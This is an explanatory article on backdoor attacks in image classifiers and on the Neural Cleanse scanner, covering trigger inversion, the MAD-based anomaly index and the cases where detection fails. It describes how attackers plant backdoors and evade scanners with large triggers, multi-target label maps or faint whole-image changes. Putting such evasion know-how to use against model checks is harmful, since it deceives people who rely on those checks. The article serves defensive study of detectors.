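# How backdoor scanners look for one outlying target label, and why they fail when there are many

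## What is a backdoor scanner looking for?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor scanner is a program that checks a finished model for such behaviour before anyone relies on it. Most of the research is on image classifiers, where the trigger can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of a picture.

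An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class, such as the ten digits from 0 to 9. The class with the highest probability becomes the picture's label. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, often millions of them, so that its labels match the correct labels of a large collection of example pictures as closely as possible. The developer or buyer then checks accuracy on a validation set of labelled pictures that were not used in training. People usually trust a classifier because it scores well on this set, but the score is evidence only about pictures like those in the set, and an ordinary validation set does not contain the attacker's trigger.

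### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how easily this gap can be exploited. Many users pay a cloud service to train their networks or download a model that somebody else has trained, and whoever does the training can poison the data. The attacker adds the trigger to copies of some training pictures, gives those copies the label he wants, and trains the network on them together with the clean pictures. The network learns the ordinary task from the clean pictures, and it learns from the poisoned ones to give the attacker's label to pictures that contain the trigger.

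Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, a spot that is always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower. The network gave triggered digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a second experiment, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

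Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites newer attacks that edit a trained model's parameters directly, with no data and in less than a tenth of a second. A clean training set therefore doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors, and someone has to examine the model itself.

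Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with. *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues that introduced the best-known scanner, gives two differences. An adversarial alteration works on the one picture it was made for, while a trigger works on many pictures, and an adversarial attack does not require tampering with the model. The first difference is one of degree, because earlier research, as Gu and colleagues note, had already found single perturbations that fool an untampered model on many different images. Finding such a pattern therefore does not prove that anyone planted it.

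### What counts as a working backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which must stay high or the user will reject the model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker intended. In the digit experiments, an error of 0.09% against the attacker's labels corresponds to a success rate of 99.91%.

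If a trigger is meant to work only on pictures of the digit 1, the natural success rate counts only triggered 1s. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines it this way, as the fraction of triggered inputs from the chosen source classes that are classified as their designated targets. Such a backdoor can have a perfect success rate and still have no effect on about nine tenths of all triggered digits, assuming the ten digits are equally common. Someone who tested it by adding the trigger to a random batch of pictures might well conclude that it hardly worked.

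### What the scanner has to work with

A user who has just received a model is in the post-training setting. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that nearly 60% of the defences operate at this stage. They add that researchers commonly regard it as the worst case for the defender, since the attack has already succeeded by the time the defence begins.

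Xiang and colleagues set out the restrictions on the defender most fully. He does not know whether there has been an attack, how many classes the attacker chose, or which label each of them is supposed to receive. He has neither the training set nor any input that carries the trigger. He also has no clean model to compare with, because a user who had a trustworthy classifier for the same task would use that one. He has only the trained model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled inputs. The two reconstruction procedures in Xiang and colleagues' experiments used 10 and 20 pictures per class.

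Assuming that the defender has no training data is reasonable even though a supplier could hand it over, because the defender may not be able to trust it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) considers a client who has no assurance that the server trained on the dataset it claims to have used. The assumption that the defender has clean inputs is more contestable. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the defender collects them independently, with samples from every class. In the threat model of *DeBackdoor* (2025), the attacker supplies them along with the model. Yu and colleagues use no clean inputs, but they set their detection thresholds using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models that they trained themselves.

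Without a clean model for comparison, the defender has to use the suspect model itself to decide what a normal measurement looks like. Neural Cleanse does this by comparing the model's labels with one another. For each label, it reconstructs a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to inputs, then checks whether one label's pattern is abnormally small compared with the others. Whether this comparison makes sense depends on how many labels the attacker has used and in what way.

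### Which classes go where

A class pair consists of a source class and a target label. When the trigger is added to a picture from the source class, the model misclassifies it as the target label. The order matters, since making the model classify 1s as 7s is a different attack from making it classify 7s as 1s. With K classes there are K(K−1) such pairs, so the ten-digit classifier has 90. A label map specifies which of these pairs the attacker has chosen.

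In the classic attack, the all-to-one backdoor, one trigger makes the model classify every other digit as a single target, say 7. A source-specific backdoor, which Wang and colleagues call a partial backdoor, works on only some digits. It may make the model classify only 1s as 7s (one-to-one), or only 1s, 2s and 3s, and is meant to leave the remaining digits unaffected.

One trigger can also have several target labels. In the all-to-all backdoor that Gu and colleagues built, the trigger turns each digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0, so every label is a target. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term All-to-X for the case between all-to-one and all-to-all. The attacker divides the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target, using the same trigger throughout. X = 1 is the all-to-one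 attack, and X = K, where K is the number of classes, is the all-to-all attack.

Finally, the attacker may train several triggers into one model. A white square might make the model classify every digit as a 7, a grey square as a 1, and a striped square as a 4. This is a separate-trigger backdoor, and it amounts to three all-to-one backdoors in the same network.

| Label map | Example with ten digits | Triggers | Target labels | Affected class pairs (of 90) |
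|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | every other digit → 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| One-to-one | 1 → 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several-to-one | 1, 2, 3 → 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two-to-two | 1 → 7; 2 → 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One trigger, X targets (X = 3) | 0–3 → 7; 4–6 → 1; 7–9 → 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| All-to-all | each digit → the next; 9 → 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Separate triggers (three) | every other digit → 7, 1 or 4, depending on the trigger | 3 | 3 | 27 |

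Xiang and colleagues define an X2X attack, which covers all the single-trigger rows. It consists of a trigger and a set of class pairs (s, t) in which the source s always differs from the target t and no two pairs have the same source. Sources cannot repeat because there is only one trigger, and an image of a 2 with that trigger cannot be labeled both 7 and 1. An X2X attack on K classes can therefore include at most K pairs, which for the digits is 10 of the 90 possible pairs.

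The attacker can still send each of the ten digits to any of nine other labels or leave it alone, which allows almost ten billion possible maps. Xiang and colleagues argue that no collection of backdoored models can cover all these arrangements, which is a problem for a defender who wants to train a detector on examples. The table also lists only what the attacker intends. Xiang and colleagues report that one-to-one attacks almost inevitably cause "collateral damage", in which the trigger also works on class pairs that the attacker never chose.

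### Two meanings of "multi-target"

The literature often uses "multi-target" for two different kinds of attack without distinguishing them. The two rows of the table with three target labels show the difference. Both attacks infect labels 7, 1 and 4. With separate triggers, each of these labels has its own pattern that sends pictures of every other class to it, and the attack involves 27 pairs. With one trigger and three destinations, the attack involves only 10 pairs, and the trigger sends at most four of the ten digits to any one label.

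A scanner that looks for one outlying label has trouble both when many labels have their own triggers and when a single trigger leads to many labels. In the first case, it finds too many small patterns for an infected label to stand out. In the second, it may find none, because the attacker has not planted a pattern that forces all classes to the same label. A fix for the first problem may not help with the second.

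Names for these attacks vary between papers. Xiang and colleagues call the separate-trigger attack N2N, while the All-to-X paper calls a version of it One-to-N. Yu and colleagues use "all-to-all" more loosely than usual, for attacks that send inputs from a specific source class to a corresponding target. A claim that a scanner handles multi-target or all-to-all attacks is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many triggers there were and which classes each one affected.

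Complicated maps are harder for a network to learn, which may make them less attractive to an attacker. A network with an all-to-one backdoor only has to detect the trigger, but one with an all-to-all backdoor must also recognise the image's true class, because the wrong label it should give depends on that class. Xiang and colleagues therefore expect the success rate of an all-to-all attack to be no higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, and their results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, patch triggers had an average success rate of 99.73% with an all-to-one map and 91.44% when each class had a different, randomly chosen target. The models in the second case had an accuracy of 93.32% on clean images.

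Adding targets lowers the success rate much more when the attacker can poison very little. With 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured success rates of 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. They suggest that earlier work on defences tended to overlook these attacks because of such low rates. That seems a poor reason to build scanners that ignore them. Xiang and colleagues poisoned far more, using 300 pictures per source class, or about 6% of the training set when all ten classes are sources, and a trigger that works nine times out of ten is reliable enough to do harm.

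### The question the scanner must answer

Wang and colleagues want a scanner to decide whether a model contains a backdoor and, if it does, to identify the label that the backdoor targets. Seven years later, Yu and colleagues gave their own detector the same two tasks. Identifying the label is useful because a defender who knows it can reconstruct a trigger for it and retrain the model to ignore that trigger.

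Put this way, the task already leans towards the all-to-one case. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor in classification as something that sends arbitrary inputs to the same target label. They assume that most labels in an infected model remain uninfected, because an attacker who values stealth will not risk embedding many backdoors. That argument is reasonable when each further target requires another trigger, but much weaker for an all-to-all attack, which infects every label with a single trigger. For an all-to-one backdoor, "7" is a complete answer. For a one-to-one backdoor it is correct but omits the source class, and for an all-to-all backdoor the correct answer is all ten labels. The original scanner nevertheless checks every model for a backdoor with a single target label.

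## How does Neural Cleanse decide that a model is infected?

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a small pattern for each label, a step researchers call trigger inversion. The size of the pattern is the label's trigger norm. If one label's norm is far below the others, Neural Cleanse flags the model as infected and identifies that label as the target.

### Why the target label should need a smaller pattern

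A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Without a backdoor, getting a 4 classified as a 7 means changing the picture until it crosses into the 7 region. A single pattern that did this for every digit would have to outweigh all the features the network uses to tell digits apart. Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor as a shortcut between regions. The network has learned to treat the trigger as an extra feature that outweighs the rest, so adding the trigger is enough to move a picture of any class into the target label's region.

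They express the idea as an inequality. Let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger for target label t, and let δ(all→t) be the smallest change that makes the model give label t to inputs of every class. Then

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other label i.

The "at most" holds because adding the trigger already sends every input to t, so the smallest change with that effect cannot be larger than the trigger. The "far below" is an assumption. Wang and colleagues expect an attacker to keep the trigger small to avoid notice, and they expect that forcing all inputs to an uninfected label takes a much larger change. No theorem guarantees this gap, so it has to be checked empirically in each model.

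The argument also holds only if the trigger works on inputs of every class. For triggers that work only on certain source classes, Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target classes separately.

### Reconstructing a trigger for one label

The program describes a trigger with two arrays of numbers. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how strongly the trigger covers that pixel. The pattern Δ holds the trigger's colours. Adding the trigger to a picture x produces a new picture x′, in which each pixel is a mixture of the old colour and the trigger's colour:

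x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1, the trigger replaces the original colour completely, and where m is 0, the picture stays as it was. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied use only these two values. The scanner also allows values in between because it improves the trigger by gradient descent, which would not work if m could only be 0 or 1. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the result, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves it.

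For a candidate label t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following quantity over a set of clean pictures:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the candidate label t. The cross-entropy is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%, so lowering it makes the model more confident in the candidate label. The L1 norm of the mask, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of its values, so a solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has a norm of 16. λ sets how much weight the program gives to size. If λ is too low, the search returns a needlessly large pattern, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until it no longer changes the model's answers.

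Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures receive the candidate label. Their code (Wang 2018, *visualizer.py*) starts λ at zero, so the search first finds a pattern that works, whatever its size. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, the program sets λ to a preset value and the mask begins to shrink. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after each further run of ten successful steps, and divides it by about 1.84 after ten unsuccessful steps in a row, which lets the mask grow again.

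The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99% so far. It stops the search early once λ has moved both up and down and the best mask has shrunk by less than 1% in each of twenty consecutive steps. If no mask ever reaches 99%, it returns the last one it tried.

The program repeats the search from scratch for every label. The resulting norms are comparable because the required success rate is the same in every search, so each norm measures how large a trigger must be to produce roughly the same effect. Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to the exact success rate, which they set at 99%.

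The fixed rate loosens the inequality slightly. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, the attacker's trigger succeeded on 97.4% of test pictures, so it might not have met the scanner's required rate, and a pattern that does meet it could be a little larger than the trigger. They published a sample run on an infected traffic-sign model with their code. In that run, the infected label had a norm of 16.12, just above the 16 of the 4 × 4 square used in the paper. The difference is trivial compared with the run's median norm of 64.47.

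### How small is abnormally small?

The norms differ even in a clean model, because some classes are easier to imitate than others. The scanner has to estimate how much variation to expect using only the model's own norms.

An outlier distorts the mean and the standard deviation, which makes them unreliable for detecting it. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length. Four lie between 6.25 and 6.34, and the fifth is 63.1, a recording error for 6.31. The error raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41. The wrong value is therefore only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, and a rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 would miss it.

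Neural Cleanse uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from that median. In the example of the five lengths, the median is 6.28 and the MAD is 0.03, with or without the mistake, so the wrong value lies more than a thousand MADs from the median. Rousseeuw and Hubert give both measures a breakdown value of about 50%, meaning that nearly half the data would have to be wrong before the result could become arbitrarily bad.

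For normally distributed values, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 converts it to the standard deviation. *LaRA* (2026), which uses the same factor in an unrelated detection problem, gives the derivation. In a normal distribution, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.6745 standard deviations below and above the centre. Half of all values lie between them, so the median distance from the centre, which is the MAD, is 0.6745 standard deviations. The conversion factor is therefore 1/0.6745, or 1.4826.

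This gives the anomaly index of a label:

anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Wang and colleagues mark a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. They explain the threshold by saying that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 5% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, but that isn't quite the same as the probability that a value this far out is an outlier. The chance of a false alarm somewhere in the model also depends on how many labels there are.

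Some published MADs already include the factor of 1.4826, so multiplying by it again would give the wrong index. Rousseeuw and Hubert include it in their definition of the MAD, and the program includes it in the MAD it prints. In the sample run on traffic signs, the program printed a MAD of 13.24, so the infected label's index is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. In the calculations below, "MAD" means the plain median distance, without the factor.

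### An example with ten labels

Suppose a scan of a clean digit classifier gives these ten norms, sorted by size: 60, 70, 78, 84, 90, 96, 102, 110, 120 and 135. The two middle values are 90 and 96, so the median is 93. The distances from 93 are 33, 23, 15, 9, 3, 3, 9, 17, 27 and 42. When these are sorted, the middle two are 15 and 17, so the MAD is 16.

Now suppose an attacker has planted an all-to-one backdoor for the label whose norm was 96, and its norm drops to 15. The other nine norms stay the same.

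| | Clean model | One infected label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | 60 | 15 |
| Median | 93 | 87 |
| MAD | 16 | 20 |
| 1.4826 × MAD | 23.72 | 29.65 |
| Index of the lowest label | 33 / 23.72 = 1.39 | 72 / 29.65 = 2.43 |
| Verdict | clean | infected |

The scanner classifies both models correctly. In the infected model, it flags only the target label, because the next-lowest label, at 60, has an index of only 0.91.

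The infected label changes the median and MAD that the scanner uses to judge it. Against the clean model's median and MAD, a norm of 15 would have had an index of 3.29. Moving one label from the middle of the list to the bottom lowers the median and raises the MAD, so the index falls to 2.43. With a single infected label, the index is still high enough for the scanner to flag that label.

The example also shows how large a gap the test requires. With a median of 87 and a MAD of 20, the scanner flags a label only if its norm is below about 27.7. A reconstructed trigger of size 28 would be missed, even though it is less than half the size of the next smallest. The index also has a maximum, because a norm cannot be negative. Here even a trigger of size zero would reach only 87 / 29.65 = 2.93. If the norms of the uninfected labels varied so much that 1.4826 times the MAD was more than half the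 median, the scanner could not flag any label, however small its trigger.

Neural Cleanse treats only unusually small norms as signs of infection, because a backdoor shortcut should make the target label easier to reach. If the highest norm in the clean model were 200 instead of 135, the median and the MAD would not change, and that label would have an index of 4.51. It would be a clear outlier, but only because the model is unusually hard to push towards that label. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore the upper end of the distribution. They also acknowledge that L1 norms, unlike the normal distribution, are not symmetric, and rely on later statistical work which found that the MAD can be used on asymmetric data too.

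This method requires the labels in the middle of the list to be normal. Wang and colleagues "assume the majority of labels remain uninfected", reasoning that an attacker would avoid planting many backdoors in one model because that would increase the risk of discovery. The statistics depend on this assumption, since a median taken mostly from infected labels would make small triggers look ordinary. Wang and colleagues' experiments with several triggers also showed that a bare majority of clean labels is not enough for reliable detection.

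### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on six infected models, each with a single target label. They trained four of them with the BadNets method, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training images with a white square in the bottom right corner. These four models recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig).

The other two were face-recognition models published by the inventors of the Trojan attack. In that attack, the attacker designs the trigger to activate particular neurons as strongly as possible. This creates a strong connection between the trigger and the target label without access to the original training data. One model's trigger was a square, and the other's was a watermark made of text and a symbol.

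All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The infected label's norm was always much smaller than the smallest norm among the uninfected labels. The scanner classified every model correctly, but there were only eleven, since the two Trojan models came from the same clean original. Every backdoor was also of the all-to-one kind that the scanner was designed to find.

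| Infected model | Labels | Norm of the planted trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger | Uninfected labels wrongly tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0 |

In these tests the reconstructed trigger was always smaller than the planted one, as the inequality implies. In the four BadNets models it also appeared in the same place and looked roughly similar. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the penalty on size removes pixels that are unnecessary for the backdoor. In the PubFig model, less than a third of the original square was enough to activate the backdoor.

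In the Trojan models, however, the program found patterns in different parts of the picture from the planted triggers, with norms an eleventh and about a sixth as large. Wang and colleagues think that tuning specific neurons also affects others, so a wider range of patterns sets off the backdoor and the search finds the smallest. They compared the 1% of neurons near the end of the network that mattered most for the planted trigger with the 1% that mattered most for the pattern the program found. In the BadNets models, the neurons common to both sets made up between 58% and 89% of all the neurons in the two sets combined, compared with only 10% and 12% in the Trojan models.

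A reconstructed trigger that looks different from the planted one may still reveal the right backdoor, and the repair experiments test this. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of a sample of clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and briefly retrained each model on the sample. The planted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in every model. In the four BadNets models, the same retraining without any trigger left the rate above 93%, so the reconstructed trigger must have activated the planted backdoor. The evidence is weaker for the two Trojan models, where retraining on clean pictures alone cut the rate to 10.9% in one and zero in the other.

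In the main experiments, the search used the training data, which a defender often does not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with half of each test set and reached the same verdict on every model. Half the test set was about 500 pictures per class for the digits, but only about five per person for PubFig.

The scanner was less precise at identifying the target label. It tagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one in the YouTube Face model, and one uninfected label in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem in practice. They argue that the wrongly tagged labels are easier to reach than the others, which is useful for the user to know, and they found that patching them as well reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is a fair answer for someone who only wants to repair the model, but someone who wants to know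 which label the attacker targeted in YouTube Face has 24 candidates and must rely on the smallest norm to pick the right one.

### Models with thousands of labels

Scan time grows with the number of labels. The published code takes about ten minutes to scan all 43 traffic sign labels. Scanning the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full scan of the Trojan models would take up to 17 days.

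Neural Cleanse also has a faster version of the scan, which works because the search finds an approximate trigger quickly and spends most of its time refining it. This version runs the search for all labels at once, ranks the labels by the norm of their triggers after every iteration, and lists the 100 with the smallest norms. After about ten iterations, the list changes little. Once more than 50 of the listed labels have stayed the same between iterations ten times in a row, the program drops the labels that are not on the list and completes the search for the 100 that are.

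The median of those 100 labels would be far too low, because the program chose them for their small norms. It therefore also completes the search for another 100 labels, picked at random, to estimate the normal spread. On YouTube Face, the whole procedure took 1.3 hours, 75% less than the full scan. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and the number of wrongly tagged labels fell from 23 to nine. The main tests also used this version for the two Trojan models.

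### When the trigger is not small

An attacker can undermine the inequality by choosing a larger trigger. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, or from 1.6% to 25% of the picture, and the reconstructed trigger grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, the reconstructed trigger's norm was no longer distinguishable from those of the uninfected labels, and the index fell below the threshold.

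The scanner can catch larger triggers when the uninfected labels are harder to reach. Wang and colleagues found that reaching them becomes harder as the number of classes increases. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in the YouTube Face model, but only up to 18% in the model for the ten digits. They point out that people are more likely to notice a large trigger, though they leave open whether an attacker could make one inconspicuous. Making the trigger more complex did not by itself help the attacker, since the scanner still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models when they replaced the white square with one of randomly coloured pixels.

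An attacker can also train several triggers for the same target label. Wang and colleagues trained the traffic-sign model on nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, all leading to one label. The search returns one pattern per label, so a single round of scanning and repair found and removed only one of the nine. Three rounds reduced the success rate of every trigger to below 5%.

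Papers from 2026 still use the test for comparison. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) includes Neural Cleanse among the defences it audits, and *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) runs it as a baseline with the cut-off still at 2. Jindal and colleagues adapted it to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and included attacks that change the whole picture too faintly for people to notice. The scanner's scores separated infected from clean models no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.495, where guessing gives 0.5.

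They attribute this to how the search measures size. The L1 norm penalises a trigger for covering more of the picture but not for how much it changes the colours, so the search drives a few pixels to extreme values and does not reconstruct a faint change spread over the whole picture. A trigger that faint can be invisible to a person and still be large by Neural Cleanse's measure.

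## How reliable is the verdict when at most one label is a target?

Wang and colleagues' scanner judged all eleven models in the original tests correctly. Researchers who later ran it on other networks often got wrong verdicts, even when the trigger was a small patch and the attacker had only one target label. Some of these errors come from the way the index is calculated, which makes it unreliable when a model has very few or very many labels. Other errors occur because a small pattern can imitate some clean labels much more easily than others.

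### Models with few labels

A classifier with two labels, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, gives the test only two norms to compare. Call them a and b, with a the smaller. The median is (a + b)/2, so each norm lies (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is the median of these two equal distances, which is again (b − a)/2. Both labels therefore have the same index:

[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

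With two labels, the norms cancel out of the score. An infected label with a norm of 1 and a clean one with a norm of 1,000 both score 0.67, and so do two clean labels with norms of 90 and 100. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model as clean. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and concluded that Neural Cleanse does not apply to binary classification.

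A third label hardly helps. With three norms, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring values, so the verdict depends on how close together the two largest norms are. A clean model with norms of 60, 90 and 95 would have an index of 4.05 and trigger a false alarm, while an infected one with norms of 10, 60 and 100 would have an index of 0.84 and pass as clean.

Ten labels are enough for the test to work, but small random differences between runs can still change its verdict. The MAD of ten values is the average of the fifth- and sixth-smallest distances from the median, so it depends directly on only two of them. In the ten-digit example above, the infected label had a norm of 15 and an index of 2.43. The search starts from random values, so a second run might change the norms of two clean labels from 70 to 62 and from 110 to 116. The median would stay at 87, but the MAD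 would rise from 20 to 26 and the index would fall to 1.87. The scanner would then miss the backdoor, even though the infected label's norm had not changed.

By the usual large-sample approximation, the scaled MAD of ten values from a normal distribution has a typical error of about 37% of the true spread, compared with 22% for the ordinary standard deviation. This extra noise is the tradeoff for the MAD's resistance to outliers.

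The scaled MAD is also biased in small samples, because the factor 1.4826 is exact only in the limit of infinitely many values. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) describes the small-sample biases as serious and estimates correction factors from ten million simulated samples. For two values drawn from a normal distribution, the scaled MAD averages 0.84 of the true standard deviation. Neural Cleanse uses 1.4826 regardless of the number of labels. When the estimated spread is too small, ordinary labels look like outliers.

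### Models with many labels

Wang and colleagues justified the threshold of 2 with a 95% figure that applies to one label, but the scanner flags the model if any of its labels crosses the threshold. The figure therefore doesn't support Qiu and colleagues' restatement of it, that a model whose index exceeds 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor.

Suppose the norms of clean labels are independent and normally distributed, and the scanner uses their true centre and spread. Each clean label then has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the centre. The chance that none of N clean labels falls that low is 0.97725 to the power N, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

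| Labels | Chance of at least one false tag | Expected false tags | Threshold that limits the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | almost 100% | 29 | 3.94 |

The YouTube Face model has 1,283 labels, so it is unsurprising that the scanner tagged 23 uninfected ones. With ten labels, the true risk of a false alarm is probably above 21%, because the scanner estimates the spread from the same ten values it tests.

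Even a 21% risk of a false alarm makes an alarm weak evidence when backdoors are rare. If one ten-label model in a hundred had a backdoor and the scanner caught every one, only about 5% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this by raising the threshold with the number of comparisons. Let Φ(θ) be the probability that a standard normal value lies below θ. By symmetry, this is also the probability that a clean label does not fall more than θ standard deviations below the centre. For N independent labels, the probability that none of them does is Φ(θ)^N. Setting this equal to 1 − β, where β is the false-alarm rate the defender will accept, and solving for θ gives

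θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

With β = 0.05, this produces the thresholds in the last column of the table.

The correction makes real backdoors harder to catch. In the ten-digit example, the infected label has an index of 2.43, so the scanner would miss it under a threshold of 2.57. It would also miss the infected YouTube Face model, whose index of 3.91 is just below the threshold of 3.94. A threshold on raw norms can't be raised much further, since even a trigger of size zero would score only 2.93 in the ten-digit example. Xiang and colleagues avoid this limit by applying their threshold to the reciprocals of the trigger sizes, which grow without bound as the trigger shrinks.

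Measured false-alarm rates do not follow the formula closely. Wang and colleagues' clean YouTube Face model had an index below 2, which would be practically impossible with 1,283 independent, normally distributed norms. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 28% of clean-model runs with ten classes, 38% with 43 and 90% with 40. Each figure comes from ten models, each scanned five times. The number of labels cannot explain why 40 classes caused far more false alarms than 43, so the classes themselves must matter too. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) found that Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten clean traffic-sign models, even though they ran each search three times and kept the smallest pattern. Xiang and colleagues' 2023 comparison also recorded false alarms.

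### Small triggers that nobody planted

A clean model may have a label that a small pattern can force on almost any picture. Researchers call this a natural backdoor. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found one in a VGG16 network downloaded from the official PyTorch site. A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the network assign the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. For comparison, they used a trigger planted in another ImageNet model, which covered 4.6% of the picture.

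"Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models" reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, mostly image classifiers, with at least one in every model. It attributes them mainly to the composition of the training data. The total includes patterns that work on only one source class and changes spread over the whole image, so it does not show how often Neural Cleanse would raise an alarm. The scanner flags a natural backdoor only if its pattern is much smaller than those for the other labels. If every label had an equally small pattern, the median would also be low and none would stand out.

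Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, give an example of such a pattern. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" that nobody had planted. It resembled an aeroplane, and the model labelled the pictures "airplane" because the search had found a feature of the class, not a backdoor. They propose repairing a copy of the suspect model, then looking for a pattern that works on the original but not on the copy, since a natural pattern should work on both. For patch triggers, this detected backdoors better than Neural Cleanse at every poisoning level they tried.

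Qiu and colleagues saw similar patterns in deep networks. They trained a pair of models, one clean and one backdoored, for each of four architectures with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The trigger covered 3.5% of the picture and worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse gave the right verdict on both models of a pair only for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two of the other seven pairs and neither model in the remaining five. As the networks got deeper, the reconstructed patterns looked less like the trigger and more like the target class.

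Qiu and colleagues attribute the failures to the more abstract features of complex networks. With only one model per setting, however, some of the failures could be due to chance. Lukas and Kerschbaum also found backdoors easier to detect in larger models, but those models were trained on larger datasets, so the two results do not show whether depth itself is the problem.

Whether an alarm over a natural backdoor counts as false depends on what the user wants to know. The alarm is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but it is poor evidence that the supplier tampered with it. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, take a similar view after a multi-year US intelligence research programme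 on backdoor detection. They say that learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

### Clean labels that hide the target

Clean labels that are easy to imitate can also cause the scanner to miss a planted backdoor. If two clean labels in the ten-digit example had norms of 20 and 25 instead of 60 and 70, the infected label's norm of 15 would still be the smallest. But the MAD would rise from 20 to 28, and the infected label's index would fall from 2.43 to 1.73.

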